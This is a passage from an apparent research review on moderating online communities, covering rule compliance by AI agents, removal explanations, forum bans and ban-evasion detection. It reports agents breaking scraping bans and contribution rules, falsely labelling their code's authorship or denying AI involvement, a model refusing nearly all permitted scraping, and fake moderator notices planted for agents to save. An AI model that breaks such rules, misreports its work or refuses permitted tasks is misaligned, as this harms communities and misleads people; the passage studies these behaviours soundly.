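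Agents can also miss rules on the page itself. None of the services could read text that appeared only after the page ran JavaScript, and xAI's read only the first 0.5 MB of a page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reused stored copies of pages, so an agent might not see a new rule for 30 minutes to more than a day. A forum that wants these agents to see a message like the one on r/science should put it in plain text near the top of the page.

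Other agents can open the rules but don't look for them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four coding agents on 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects, each with a written rule about AI-generated code. The agents worked on private copies of the projects and were told to fix a problem and prepare the change for submission.

Some projects keep such rules in a file that the agent's software loads automatically. When the rules were in a file that didn't load automatically, agents opened it in only 12 of 347 attempts (3.5%). In 242 of the 248 attempts that broke a rule, the agent never opened the file.

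### Agents that see the rules and break them anyway

Yang and colleagues then copied the exact rule into the file that loads automatically, so the agents no longer had to find it. In a separate test, they let each agent finish its work. If it had broken a rule, they told it which one and asked it to correct the work. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

| What the rule required | Agent left to find the rule | Rule placed in its instructions | After one correction |
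|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run certain checks on the code | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Do not submit AI-generated code | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |

Putting the rule in the instructions made disclosure much more common for three of the four agents, but it did little for the other two rules. The correction worked far better for checks. It resembles Post Guidance because the agent learns what is wrong with a particular piece of work and has a chance to fix it.

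However, even after learning that a project didn't accept AI-generated code, the agents withdrew their work in only 13 of 117 cases. GPT-5.5, which Yang and colleagues describe as the strongest model they tested, never withdrew its work. Some projects also require a person to carry out certain steps. No agent followed such a rule without being corrected, though each agent made only nine or ten attempts.

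Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will add a step to their work but resist undoing the work. Another possible reason is that the user had asked for a fix, and models often put a user's request ahead of other text they read, so an agent might understand the ban but give it a lower priority. In both cases, repeating the ban is unlikely to help much. Yang and colleagues recommend enforcing it outside the agent, for example with software that automatically closes the submission.

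Agents can also give false information while appearing to comply. Some agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex or DeepSeek-V4-Pro disclosed that AI had written the code but named Claude, a competitor's model, as the author. Others ticked a box stating that no AI was involved. The software running the agent already has the model's name, so it could add an accurate label itself.

In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether agents obey bans on scraping, the automated collection of a website's content. They asked six agents to scrape the home pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit it and 269 that don't. With a plain request, five of the agents went ahead on nearly every site that prohibited scraping. The sixth, Grok, did not scrape 11% of them.

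Most agents that were given links to each site's rules read the rules but often didn't follow them. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, yet it complied on only 14% of the prohibited sites. Pasting the full rules into the request raised compliance to more than 70% for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Qwen3 Max still complied only 3% of the time.

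Misunderstanding may explain many of the violations. On 1,024 of the prohibited sites, the terms of service banned scraping but robots.txt did not. Imperial and colleagues examined a sample of 1,260 violations, and in 535 of them the agent had given a reason. In 70% of those cases, it relied on robots.txt and disregarded the terms, and in another 18.5% it misread the terms as allowing scraping. The stated reasons may not be the real causes, and the agent gave no reason for most of the sampled violations. Even so, a site could remove one source of confusion by making its terms and robots.txt agree.

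Imperial and colleagues also gave 180 people a similar choice. With a plain request, people declined to scrape 49% of the prohibited sites, far more than the agents did. But they also declined 39% of the permitted ones, so general caution explained much of their refusal. With the rules and a strong legal warning, they declined 65% of the prohibited sites and 46% of the permitted ones. Claude Opus 4.6, with the rules pasted in but no warning, declined 84% and only 8%. An agent can therefore be better than people at applying a rule once it has the text.

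The operator can undo this with a single sentence. When the request included an instruction to ignore the site's rules, GPT-5.2 followed the rules 12% of the time and Grok less than 1%. Claude refused almost every request, but it also refused 98.5% of the time on sites that allowed scraping. It seems to have reacted to the suspicious instruction without checking what the rules were. Unlike a newcomer to r/science, who could read the message and decide what to do, an agent also has to weigh a community's rules against its operator's instructions.

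### Rule files and checks designed for agents

*ai.txt* (2025) proposes that websites publish their rules in a file made for AI agents. The agent's software can enforce the rules directly or pass them to the model as ordinary text. In preliminary tests, agents followed the rules with both methods, but the researchers had equipped these agents to use the file. Direct enforcement looks more promising for bans, because it doesn't depend on how the model ranks a site's rules against a request from the agent's operator.

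*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a similar file, agent-permissions.json, which sets out what automated visitors may do on a site and on what terms. It depends on developers choosing to support it and won't stop anyone who ignores it. If the file conflicts with a site's existing terms, it could also add to the confusion that Imperial and colleagues found.

Checking a post before it goes up relies less on cooperation. The software can block an unsuitable post whether a person or an agent wrote it, and the response to corrections in Yang and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents would fix some kinds of mistake. But the check would have to cover every way of posting, because an agent may send posts straight to the site's servers without opening the form where Post Guidance appears. An agent could also keep rewording a blocked post until it got through, so communities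 might need to limit attempts or send a post to a moderator after several failures.

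## What platform records show about removals, explanations and bans

Platforms can test a welcome message by showing it to randomly chosen users, but few would leave threats up at random to test the effect of removing them. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) point out in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* that such an experiment would expose people to harmful content and that malicious users could exploit it. Most evidence about sanctions therefore comes from records of what people did before and after a sanction.

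People whose posts get removed differ from other users, and they may calm down after a heated argument whether or not a moderator steps in. To show from platform records that a sanction changed anything, researchers therefore have to estimate what the same people would have done without it.

### Explanations after a removal

In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts to see how removal explanations related to users' later behavior. The explanations often taught users about a community's norms, and users who received one were less likely to break rules later.

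But moderators decide who gets an explanation. The moderators whom Abonizio and colleagues observed coached people they thought were sincere, and sincere people might have improved anyway. The link in the Reddit data is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment that assigned explanations at random would provide.

Explanations may also affect people who see them given to others. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) covers 85.5 million posts in r/AskReddit and r/science. It matches users who saw someone else's removal explanation in June 2022 with similar users who saw none. Those who saw one later posted more and interacted more with others. Matching makes the two groups alike only in what the researchers measured, and users who post more don't necessarily write better posts.

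In *Who, Why, and How*, a much larger recent study of which explanations work best, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They counted users as complying if they neither cut back sharply on posting nor had an unusually large share of later posts removed. Compliance was about 8 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from a shared "modteam" account, and 4.5 points higher than after one from a moderator's personal account. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's message less personally.

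Bots also handle different cases. More than half of their messages were about a problem with the user's account, such as being too new, compared with about 15% of messages sent from personal accounts. Someone with a new account only has to wait. The bots' advantage persisted within each type of violation, but cases of the same type can differ in seriousness. Everyone in the data received an explanation, so the study can't show whether giving an explanation is better than giving none.

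The best wording seemed to depend on the violation. Messages with step-by-step reasoning were followed by fewer repeat violations when the problem was formatting, which users can fix. Long messages were followed by more repeat violations, especially after harmful or illegal posts. Zhou and colleagues say their data can't establish cause, and moderators may well write more to people they expect to break the rules again.

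### Using the delay before a removal

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Its moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018. They usually replied with the reason and instructions for appealing. A third removal within six months led to a temporary ban.

*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) first compared the ten comments people made before a removal with the ten they made after it. Across 2,752 removals, people broke fewer rules afterwards, swore less and commented more often. However, their rule-breaking had been rising until the removal, so they might have calmed down without it.

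The researchers then made use of the moderators' delays. About 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment, and some people kept commenting in the meantime. The researchers compared each person's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. They also paired each person with someone else whose comment moderators took slightly longer to remove. When the first person's comment was removed, the second person had gone just as long since breaking a rule but had not yet been sanctioned. If time alone calmed people down, both should have improved.

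Only the first group did. Their rate of rule-breaking fell by a statistically significant amount, both in the discussion where they had broken the rule (1,139 pairs) and elsewhere in the subreddit (775 pairs). The same comparison gave no good evidence that removals reduced swearing or made people more persuasive or more active, so the improvements in the first analysis may have had other causes.

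This is good evidence of an immediate effect, but it covers only one comment before the removal and one after. It also leaves out people who stopped commenting or switched to a new account, and people were somewhat more likely to leave after a removal. Since moderators usually explained their decisions, the result reflects the combined effect of removal and explanation.

Behaviour doesn't always improve after a sanction. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a study of Wikipedia in which editors were more likely to break rules after a temporary block, though that study didn't claim the block was the cause.

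### Comments just above and below a threshold

Facebook's software gives each comment a score for how likely it is to break the rules on violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author.

Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are nearly alike. If people whose comments fall just on either side of it then behave differently from each other, the deletion is the likely reason. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study 412 million comments that adults in the United States wrote in summer 2022.

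The threshold doesn't settle every case. Facebook may delete a comment below it after a user's report, and other systems may spare a comment above it. The researchers therefore calculated:

effect of a deletion = jump in later violations at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion

Suppose crossing the threshold raises the chance of deletion from 20% to 70%, and authors just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than those just below. Dividing 0.06 by the 0.5 increase in the chance of deletion gives 0.12 fewer violations per deletion.

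In the real data, a deletion led to about 0.12 fewer violations over the next week among people without a recent offence. Similar people just below the threshold averaged 0.23, so the deletion prevented roughly half. The deletion also led them to write 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks, the reduction in violations had lasted, but the effect on commenting had shrunk to about two comments and could have been due to chance. Results were similar but less certain for repeat offenders, whom Facebook also suspended for a day.

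In threads with no more than 20 comments, a deletion also led to about 0.9 fewer violations by people other than the comment's author, probably because they had one less provocation to answer. They can't have been afraid of the same penalty, because they had no sign that Facebook had deleted anything. Deletions had no clear effect on others in longer threads, and hiding comments had no detectable effect anywhere.

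These estimates apply to borderline comments and may not hold for blatant threats. Comments just below the deletion threshold were often hidden already, so the study compares deleting with hiding and may understate the effect of deleting. Facebook's own systems also determine what counts as a later violation, so people who learned to word their threats to evade the software would appear to have reformed.

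### Closing whole forums

Reddit sometimes bans an entire subreddit but lets its members keep their accounts. In 2015 it closed r/fatpeoplehate, where people ridiculed pictures of overweight strangers, and the racist forum r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 of r/CoonTown. They matched each with someone from similar forums whose account had a similar age, score and number of posts. Any change across Reddit at the same time should have affected the matched users as well.

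After the bans, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members stopped posting on Reddit, twice the rate among matched users. For r/CoonTown, 19% stopped, compared with 16% of matched users. Among those who stayed, the use of hateful words relative to matched users fell by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. The use of a broader list of words typical of the two forums fell by 82% and 59%. Former members became more active in hundreds of other subreddits, but hate speech there didn't rise significantly. Members also set up replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but these soon died out or were banned by Reddit.

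Newer work suggests that the fall in hate speech overstates how much people changed. The counts from before the ban include posts in the banned forums, so closing those forums would have reduced the total even if nobody wrote differently elsewhere. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, avoided this problem when they studied the later ban of about 2,000 subreddits in June 2020. They left out everything written in the banned forums and compared former members' comments in the rest of Reddit with those of other users.

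Former members used about 20% fewer slurs after the ban. Most of the reduction remained when the researchers compared comments within the same subreddit or thread, so people hadn't just moved to politer forums. The fall is much smaller than 80% or 90%, but it is better evidence that people changed how they wrote. The researchers counted only known slurs, so they would have missed new or coded ones.

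The two studies also differ on whether people leave Reddit after their forum is banned. In 2020, members of banned forums were no more likely to quit Reddit than other users, and the most active members commented 5–10% more on the rest of the site. The groups aren't quite comparable, because the 2015 study included only users with at least five posts in a banned forum, while the 2020 study required only one comment. In 2015, many users were also moving to a rival site, Voat. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate there, and concede that Reddit had made these people "someone else's problem".

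### When a banned community moves

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) tracked two communities that moved from Reddit to other websites. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame their looks for their lack of relationships, moved to incels.co after Reddit banned the forum in 2017. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved to thedonald.win after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020.

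The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one trend line to the period before and another to the period after, leaving out the 15 days on either side of the move. They used the gap between the lines to estimate the effect of the move.

| Change after the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | −55% | −73% |
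| People posting per day | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers per day | −30% | −150% |
| Posts by a typical member found on both sites | −43% | −31% |
| Share of toxic posts, among those about the group's usual targets | +42% | no clear change |

The first three rows and the last give the change as a percentage of the average before the move. Some falls exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing quickly, so its level just before the move was well above that average.

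The researchers found 8,651 usernames on both r/The_Donald and its new site, and 286 on both r/Incels and its new site. Those people typically posted less after the move than before. The average number of posts per person was still higher on the new sites than it had been on Reddit, but this was because the less active members hadn't moved, so the increase isn't evidence that the bans energised people.

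The community from r/The_Donald became smaller and more hostile. Its daily posts fell to 45% of their earlier number, while the toxic share rose to 1.42 times its earlier level. If people discussed their usual targets as often as before, there would be about a third fewer toxic posts per day. That doesn't necessarily mean less danger, since a small group of committed people can do serious harm.

This evidence is weaker than the Facebook study's because there is no comparison group. Other events around the time of a move could have affected the results, and the protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 did coincide with a surge on thedonald.win. The study also can't track people who took a new username or went somewhere else.

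### Who learns from a removal notice

On Facebook and r/ChangeMyView, the person who broke the rule could read the notice, remember it and write the next comment differently. When an AI agent breaks a rule, the notice goes to an account, the software's design determines whether it is stored, and the operator can change what the agent does next. The most useful explanation therefore depends on whether the agent or its operator can learn from it.

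**An agent with lasting memory** is the closest to a human member, provided that its software fetches and saves the notice. The agent may reread its note weeks later without the original discussion, so the explanation has to make sense on its own. It should include the full rule, the community where it applies and what to do instead. A participant interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complained that TikTok's notices mention only "a Community Guidelines violation". An agent that saved such a notice would have no specific rule to apply next time. If the notice left out where the rule applied, the agent might follow one subreddit's formatting rule everywhere.

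The speed of removal also matters, because an OpenClaw agent on its default timer would check in four times during a two-hour wait and could repeat the mistake each time. A hostile member could also post a fake moderator's notice for the agent to save. To prevent this, moderators could send real notices through a channel that ordinary members can't use, and the agent's software could ignore any others.

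**An agent that starts afresh each session** can't use a notice that arrives after the session ends, so it needs the explanation while it is still trying to post. The message can be brief as long as it identifies the fault and the fix, much like the corrections that got Yang and colleagues' coding agents to run the checks they had skipped. Explaining the community's values would help only if it changed that post.

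The website could also record the removals and, when the account next tries to post, send a reminder that moderators have already removed two of its posts for advertising. This would work until the operator opened a new account.

The findings about people are most likely to apply when a human operator reads the notice. But the operator may never have seen the post, so the notice needs to include a copy of it, the time it was posted and the account name, along with the rule it broke, the penalty for a repeat and a way to appeal. If several of the operator's agents made the same mistake, one notice covering all of them would be more useful than a separate warning to each.

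The notice also has to reach the operator. A message to the account's inbox may go only to the agent, so sites would need a separate contact address for the operator. As with Post Guidance, a spammer could use the explanation to get past the filter.

Removal can help even if no one receives the notice. The Facebook study found that deleting a comment improved other people's behaviour even though they didn't know about the deletion. Agents that read the thread would also have one less hostile comment to respond to, though how much that changes their replies would need testing.

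Researchers will find it harder to learn from agents' records than from people's. Srinivasan and colleagues could assume that the same person wrote an account's next comment. If an agent's comments improve after a removal, the agent may have used a saved note, or its operator may have changed the instructions or the model. Facebook's threshold method would still measure a deletion's overall effect on the account, so a platform that labels automated accounts could analyse them separately. But the method wouldn't show whether the agent or its operator had learned from the deletion.

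### Displacement when an agent can post anywhere

The communities that left Reddit shrank partly because people had to hear about the new site, sign up and get into the habit of visiting it. An operator can set up an agent with accounts on ten sites in advance. If one site bans the agent and it skips that site, its total output falls by a tenth. But if it is instructed to place 100 advertisements a day, it can place them all on the other nine sites, and the total doesn't fall.

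The posts could also end up in worse places, because an operator who judges success by how many posts stay up has a reason to favour the sites with the least moderation. Displacement can also happen within a site, and an agent could invent variants of banned tags in seconds. Srinivasan and colleagues recount that after Instagram banned 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders, users invented variants whose posts dwelt more on self-harm.

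A banned agent might also continue the argument on other sites, as some agents have done in disputes with a community. The ban would then protect the community's own pages, but its volunteers could not remove attacks against them on those other sites.

Sanctions would push less unwanted behaviour into other communities if they led to a change in the agent's instructions, which apply on every site it uses. An operator who learns why one community objected can make that change. Communities could also warn each other about an agent, but then one moderator's false positive could shut an innocent operator out of many communities.

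Closing a forum where agents pick up bad habits might also improve their behavior elsewhere. After Reddit's 2020 ban, the use of slurs fell for about ten weeks before leveling off, and Di Lizia and Shevchenko suggest that people had been carrying the banned forums' norms into the rest of the site. An agent that keeps no notes would stop drawing on a forum's posts once it could no longer read them, but one with lasting memory could keep using what it had saved until someone deleted the file.

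## Studies of ban evasion and multiple accounts

Platforms record activity by account, so a person who returns under a new name looks like someone who left. To find out who comes back after a ban, researchers have to link accounts that their owner may want to keep separate.

A ban evader uses accounts one after another, while sockpuppets are active at the same time, so they can vote for each other and join the same arguments. A ban evader's new account, if it operates alone, leaves no such traces, and its owner has already learned something from being caught. The terms often overlap in practice. Alharbi, Dong and colleagues note in *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (2021) that some researchers use "sockpuppet" for an account opened after a ban, and Wikipedia's lists of confirmed sockpuppets include both kinds.

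### Ban evaders on Wikipedia

Those lists made the first large study of ban evasion possible. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, collected 19,395 groups of accounts that Wikipedia had confirmed and banned by March 2021, each group controlled by one person or organisation. Merging groups that shared accounts left 18,707.

The lists don't show which accounts evaded a ban, so the researchers worked it out from dates. Within each group, they paired an old account with a new one if the old account's ban was the last before the new account opened and the new account was the first opened after that ban. Suppose moderators ban account A on Monday and account B on Tuesday, and the owner opens account C on Wednesday. C forms a pair with B but not with A. This produced 32,661 pairs. The researchers kept only the first pair from each group,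 which left 8,551.

They then compared the old accounts in these pairs with other accounts that Wikipedia had banned within a week of them and that had no known successor.

| Median | Banned accounts whose owners came back | Other banned accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Time active | 18 days | 4 hours |
| Edits | 15 | 3 |
| Different pages edited | 7 | 1 |
| Time between edits | 7 hours | 3 minutes |

Future evaders were also less openly offensive. They swore less, and three people who each checked 100 usernames from both groups found one or two inappropriate names among the future evaders and seven to nine among the others.

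The pattern may mean that people who have put more effort into an account are more likely to return, but it could also come partly from how Wikipedia finds evaders. An account that made three edits in four hours gives investigators little to compare with a later account. If its owner comes back, the return may go unnoticed, and the study would count that person as having stayed away.

Half of the new accounts opened within about five days of the ban, though the delay varied greatly. The typical new account lasted three and a half days and made six edits, often on pages the banned account had edited. Niverthi and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of pages both accounts had edited by the number either had edited. The average was 0.12 for true pairs, equivalent to two accounts that each edited 14 pages and had three in common. For an original account and an unrelated banned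 account, it was 0.0001.

In 32% of pairs, the new account lasted longer than the old one. These longer-lasting accounts returned to the old accounts' pages slightly more than the other new accounts did, so evidence linking them to the old accounts was available even when moderators took longer to act.

### Predicting, detecting and matching evaders

Niverthi and colleagues trained classifiers for three moments when a moderator might want help. They evaluated most of these classifiers by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evader. Guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.

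A classifier was built to predict whether the owner of a banned account will come back. It scored 0.78, which means that given one owner who came back and one who didn't, it would rank the first as more likely to return about 78 times out of 100. Guessing would score 0.5. Most of the classifier's performance came from the account's editing history, which scored 0.72 alone, while language scored 0.56.

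The classifier predicts whether a new account belongs to the owner of a particular banned account, once the new account has made three edits. It scored 0.85 at distinguishing ban evaders' new accounts from innocent accounts opened at about the same time.

The classifier scored 0.90 at judging whether a misbehaving account that someone had reported belonged to an evader or to an unconnected troublemaker. In another test, it was given a known evader's new account and had to find the old one in a list of about 50 banned accounts. It scored 0.97 on mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 point for ranking the right account first, half a point for second, a third for third and so on. The right account was therefore nearly always at the top.

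These tests were easier than a moderator's job. The matching test always included the right answer, whereas a moderator doesn't know whether there is an earlier account to find. A working system would also have to compare each newcomer with many banned accounts, and each comparison could produce a false match. The researchers retrieved records of about 1.35 million banned accounts on Wikipedia alone.

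### The evaders nobody caught

The study's main limitation is that it includes only pairs of accounts that were both banned from Wikipedia, so it leaves out evaders who came back unnoticed. The classifiers may therefore be good at finding the kind of evader that people already find, but their scores don't show how well they would find the others.

The evidence is also partly circular. Editors who report a suspected sockpuppet often point to similar edits on the same pages. If this similarity helps to get an account confirmed, it will naturally be common among confirmed accounts.

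People who opened a new account and then behaved well are missing too. This group could be important with AI agents, because an operator might fix the fault that got an agent banned and bring it back under another name. The operator would have evaded the ban, but the behaviour that led to it would have stopped. A community would need to decide whether its ban covers only the agent as it was before the fix or everything the operator runs.

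The number of evaders who go uncaught is hard to establish. Niverthi and colleagues, citing a 2020 Reddit post, report that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. Reddit can see technical data that its volunteer moderators can't, so it can find evaders they miss. But unless Reddit also estimated how many evaders its own systems missed, the true share that moderators identify would be below 10%.

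Newer figures count removals but don't show what share of ban evaders moderators find. The social network Bluesky permanently removed 14,659 accounts or other items for ban evasion in 2025, according to BusinessGhana's *Bluesky issues its first transparency report noting rise in user reports*. Bluesky had 41.4 million users by the end of that year (Bluesky, 2026), or about one removal for every 2,800 users. A low number could mean that few people evade bans or that Bluesky catches few of them.

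Platforms can miss even accounts that openly break the rules. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) checked 11,457 accounts advertised for sale on open marketplaces and found that platforms had blocked only about 20% of them.

### Accounts that support each other

Sockpuppets that act together are easier to find than lone evaders. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied the comment sections of nine websites, including CNN and Breitbart, with 2.9 million users and 62.7 million posts. Disqus, which hosted the comments, supplied anonymised network addresses.

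The researchers assumed that one person ran two accounts if, in at least three discussions, both posted from the same IP address within 15 minutes of each other. They left out the most widely shared addresses to avoid linking strangers in the same office or behind the same national proxy. They found 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, most of which were pairs.

Some of these people were not trying to deceive anyone. In 403 groups, the accounts had nearly identical display names, so other members could easily guess the connection. In another 947 groups, called "pretenders", the names were clearly different. Moderators deleted 11% of posts by pretenders and 8% of posts by the others.

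When paired accounts appeared in the same discussion, one supported the other in 30% of cases, argued against it in 10%, and was neutral in the rest. Kumar and colleagues suggest that some people argued with themselves to attract attention or to make the opposing side look foolish. Paired accounts also cast more votes on each other's posts than random pairs of users did (9.4 versus 0.4), and nearly all of those votes were positive.

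When one person ran two accounts, the writing on the two resembled each other more than either resembled the writing of a comparable ordinary user. The accounts did not split into a respectable one and a nasty one, as one might expect. People seem to find it hard to keep up two different voices.

Even so, the classifier had difficulty recognising one sockpuppet by itself, with an AUC of 0.68. It scored 0.91 when it started from one sockpuppet and had to pick that account's partner from two others. The difference comes partly from the study's design, because the researchers had defined pairs as accounts that post together and then used posting together as a clue. But it makes sense for a moderator who has confirmed one sockpuppet to look at the accounts around it before searching the whole site.

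### Newer detectors

More recent detectors use neural networks. A common approach was to train one model on many past investigations. Such a model learns how sockpuppets write in general, but each investigation is about one person's habits. Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, trained a model to adapt quickly to each new case.

The researchers collected 23,610 Wikipedia investigations, of which 13,549 had enough data to use. In each case, the model learned from the most active account's edits, using only the page titles and the short comments editors write to describe their changes. It then had to distinguish edits by the same person's other accounts from edits that innocent people made to the same pages over the same period. This is close to a real investigation, in which moderators start from one suspect.

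The model's AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 without the practice on earlier cases. Its precision, the share of its flags that were correct, was 69%. About a third of the test edits came from sockpuppets, far more than on Wikipedia as a whole, so precision would be lower in a search of the whole site. About a quarter of edits had no comment for the model to use. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the model can't replace human investigators. They also warn that it could expose people who keep a second account for their own safety, for example to edit articles on dangerous political subjects.

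*FISSION* (Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish, September 2026) presents a detector that scores much higher. It cuts each account's history into consecutive pieces and trains a model to recognise pieces from the same account, so the model learns which habits persist over time without anyone having to label the accounts. A second step uses confirmed cases to learn which habits are typical of sockpuppets.

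FISSION had an AUC of 0.945 on 3.3 million Wikipedia accounts, 4% of which were sockpuppets. It found 75% of the sockpuppets, and 91% of the accounts it flagged were sockpuppets. However, 74% of the accounts had made only one edit, and the AUC for those was 0.68. The AUC rose to 0.94 for accounts with two edits and to at least 0.97 for those with three to nine.

These scores may be too high. FISSION used Raszewski and De Kock's data, which includes the confirmed sockpuppets' edits but only a sample of everyone else's. The resulting gaps in innocent editors' records could make their rhythm look different from a sockpuppet's. The data also doesn't show which accounts belong to the same person, so the model may have been trained on one of a person's accounts and tested on another. The result can't be compared directly with the earlier model's AUC of 0.79, because FISSION classifies whole accounts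 and the earlier model classified single edits.

### Why an automatic ban would hit mostly innocent people

A detector can be right about most accounts and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 100,000 people open accounts, and 1% of them (1,000) are evading a ban. A detector catches 80% of evaders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

- evaders flagged: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- innocent accounts flagged: 5% of 99,000 = 4,950

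Only 800 of the 5,750 flagged accounts, or 14%, belong to evaders. If the site automatically banned every flagged account, it would ban about six innocent newcomers for every evader and still miss 200 evaders. The banned evaders could open more accounts, as they have before, and many of the innocent newcomers would probably leave.

For even half of its flags to be correct, the detector would have to cut its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.8%. FISSION's published results imply a rate of about 0.3%, at which it would still wrongly flag about 9,700 of the 3.3 million accounts. If its error rates stayed the same but evaders made up 1% of accounts, its precision would fall from 91% to about 71%. It would probably do worse than that on newly opened accounts, because they have hardly any history.

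Having people review every flag is safer but slow. At five minutes each, the 5,750 cases would take about 480 hours, or 36 minutes for every evader caught.

The detector is more useful when run later, on accounts that members have already reported. If 20% of 1,000 reported accounts belonged to evaders, the same detector would flag 160 evaders and 40 innocent accounts, so 80% of its flags would be correct. Moderators can also judge the reported behavior directly, whoever owns the account.

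Platforms that have built such tools have tended to leave the decision to people. In 2021, Silicon Republic reported that the streaming site Twitch had introduced a detector that labels accounts as "likely" or "possible" evaders and notifies the channel's moderators. According to Gizmodo Australia, Twitch said the tool would not ban every account it flagged because it would make mistakes. Wikipedia's developers began a similar project in August 2025 for CheckUsers, the trusted volunteers who can see technical data about accounts. The task on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the developers track their work, was at first to display "suspicious accounts", but within two weeks they had changed this to "suggested investigations".

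Niverthi and colleagues likewise say that moderators shouldn't punish anyone on suspicion alone, and recommend such tools only for egregious cases. Appeals can correct some mistakes, but only if people file them. The model provider Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for breaking its policies. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the appeals. These figures don't show how many of the unchallenged bans were mistakes.

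### Which signals remain when a language model writes

All of these detectors learned mainly from people, who repeat themselves without meaning to. Some of the signals come from habit and others from the person's goals. Those that come from habit are more likely to fail when an AI agent does the posting.

Writing style is the clearest example of a habit. When a language model writes the text, the style depends on the model and its instructions. One operator's agents may write quite differently from each other, and two strangers' agents may sound alike because they use the same model with similar instructions. Matching accounts by style could therefore miss real connections and falsely accuse strangers of being connected. Raszewski and De Kock expect sockpuppets to use language models and say their method still needs testing on such accounts.

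This might harm Wikipedia less than other sites. When Yang, Nieweglowski and Yaish removed the words of edit comments from FISSION's input, its accuracy on active accounts fell by 0.5 percentage points. On an older set of Twitter accounts, removing the text lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, more than removing any other kind of information. Discussion forums are probably more like Twitter, since their members do little except write.

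The early warning signs that Niverthi and colleagues found would also be less informative about agents. A member who stays for weeks, edits many pages and rarely swears fits the profile of a future evader, but a well-behaved agent would fit it too.

The **timing** of a person's posts reflects when they sleep and work. An agent's timing may come from a default setting that thousands of other operators also use, so two agents that post at the same intervals may be unrelated. Timing can still show that an account is automated, even when it doesn't show who runs it.

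*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) runs into this difficulty. It classified 115,232 of 174,458 AI agents (66%) as "puppets", meaning coordinated inauthentic accounts, because they met at least one of four criteria. The most common, met by 98,504 agents, was a burst of at least three posts less than a second apart. The criterion for near-duplicate posts was met by 80,960 agents. Only 27 met the criterion closest to coordination, which required more than ten agents to post in the same thread within five seconds. In a manual check of 200 flagged accounts, 94% of the flags were judged correct. But rapid posting is expected of software and doesn't show that two accounts have the same operator.

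*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) reports, using Twitter data, that some suspicious accounts change their behaviour unusually little over time, which suggests automation. Others change a great deal, perhaps because someone has put them to a new use. An honest operator who switches an agent to a newer model could cause a similar change, so a large change is a reason to ask the operator what happened, not proof of deception.

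**Topics** depend more on purpose than writing style does. Someone who wants to change what a particular article says has to edit that article, whether they write the text themselves or have an agent do it. AI authorship should therefore reduce the overlap in pages between old and new accounts less than it reduces their similarity in style. But page overlap can't identify anyone by itself. Niverthi and colleagues compared evaders with unrelated troublemakers, who had almost no pages in common with them. A banned editor's colleagues or fellow fans would share many pages with that editor, and agents given the same task by two different operators would share many with each other.

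**Support between accounts** can also suggest that one person runs them. If someone uses ten accounts to make an opinion look popular, the accounts have to back that opinion where others can see it. Moderators can look for groups that repeatedly vote together or arrive in the same arguments, whoever writes the posts. Friends do this too, and unrelated agents might if they respond to the same posts in similar ways. Moderators can't use this method to find a ban evader who uses one account at a time.

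Network data, such as the address from which someone connects, doesn't depend on the text. It was already an imperfect way to identify people, because a household or a university can share an address. It could be less reliable for agents when unrelated operators rent machines from the same hosting company and appear to connect from the same place. It is still useful alongside other evidence, but mostly to platforms and CheckUsers. A subreddit's volunteer moderators can't see it, so they depend more on writing style and posting habits, which are the weakest evidence of who is behind an agent.

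## Interviews and surveys on moderators' work and the legitimacy of rules

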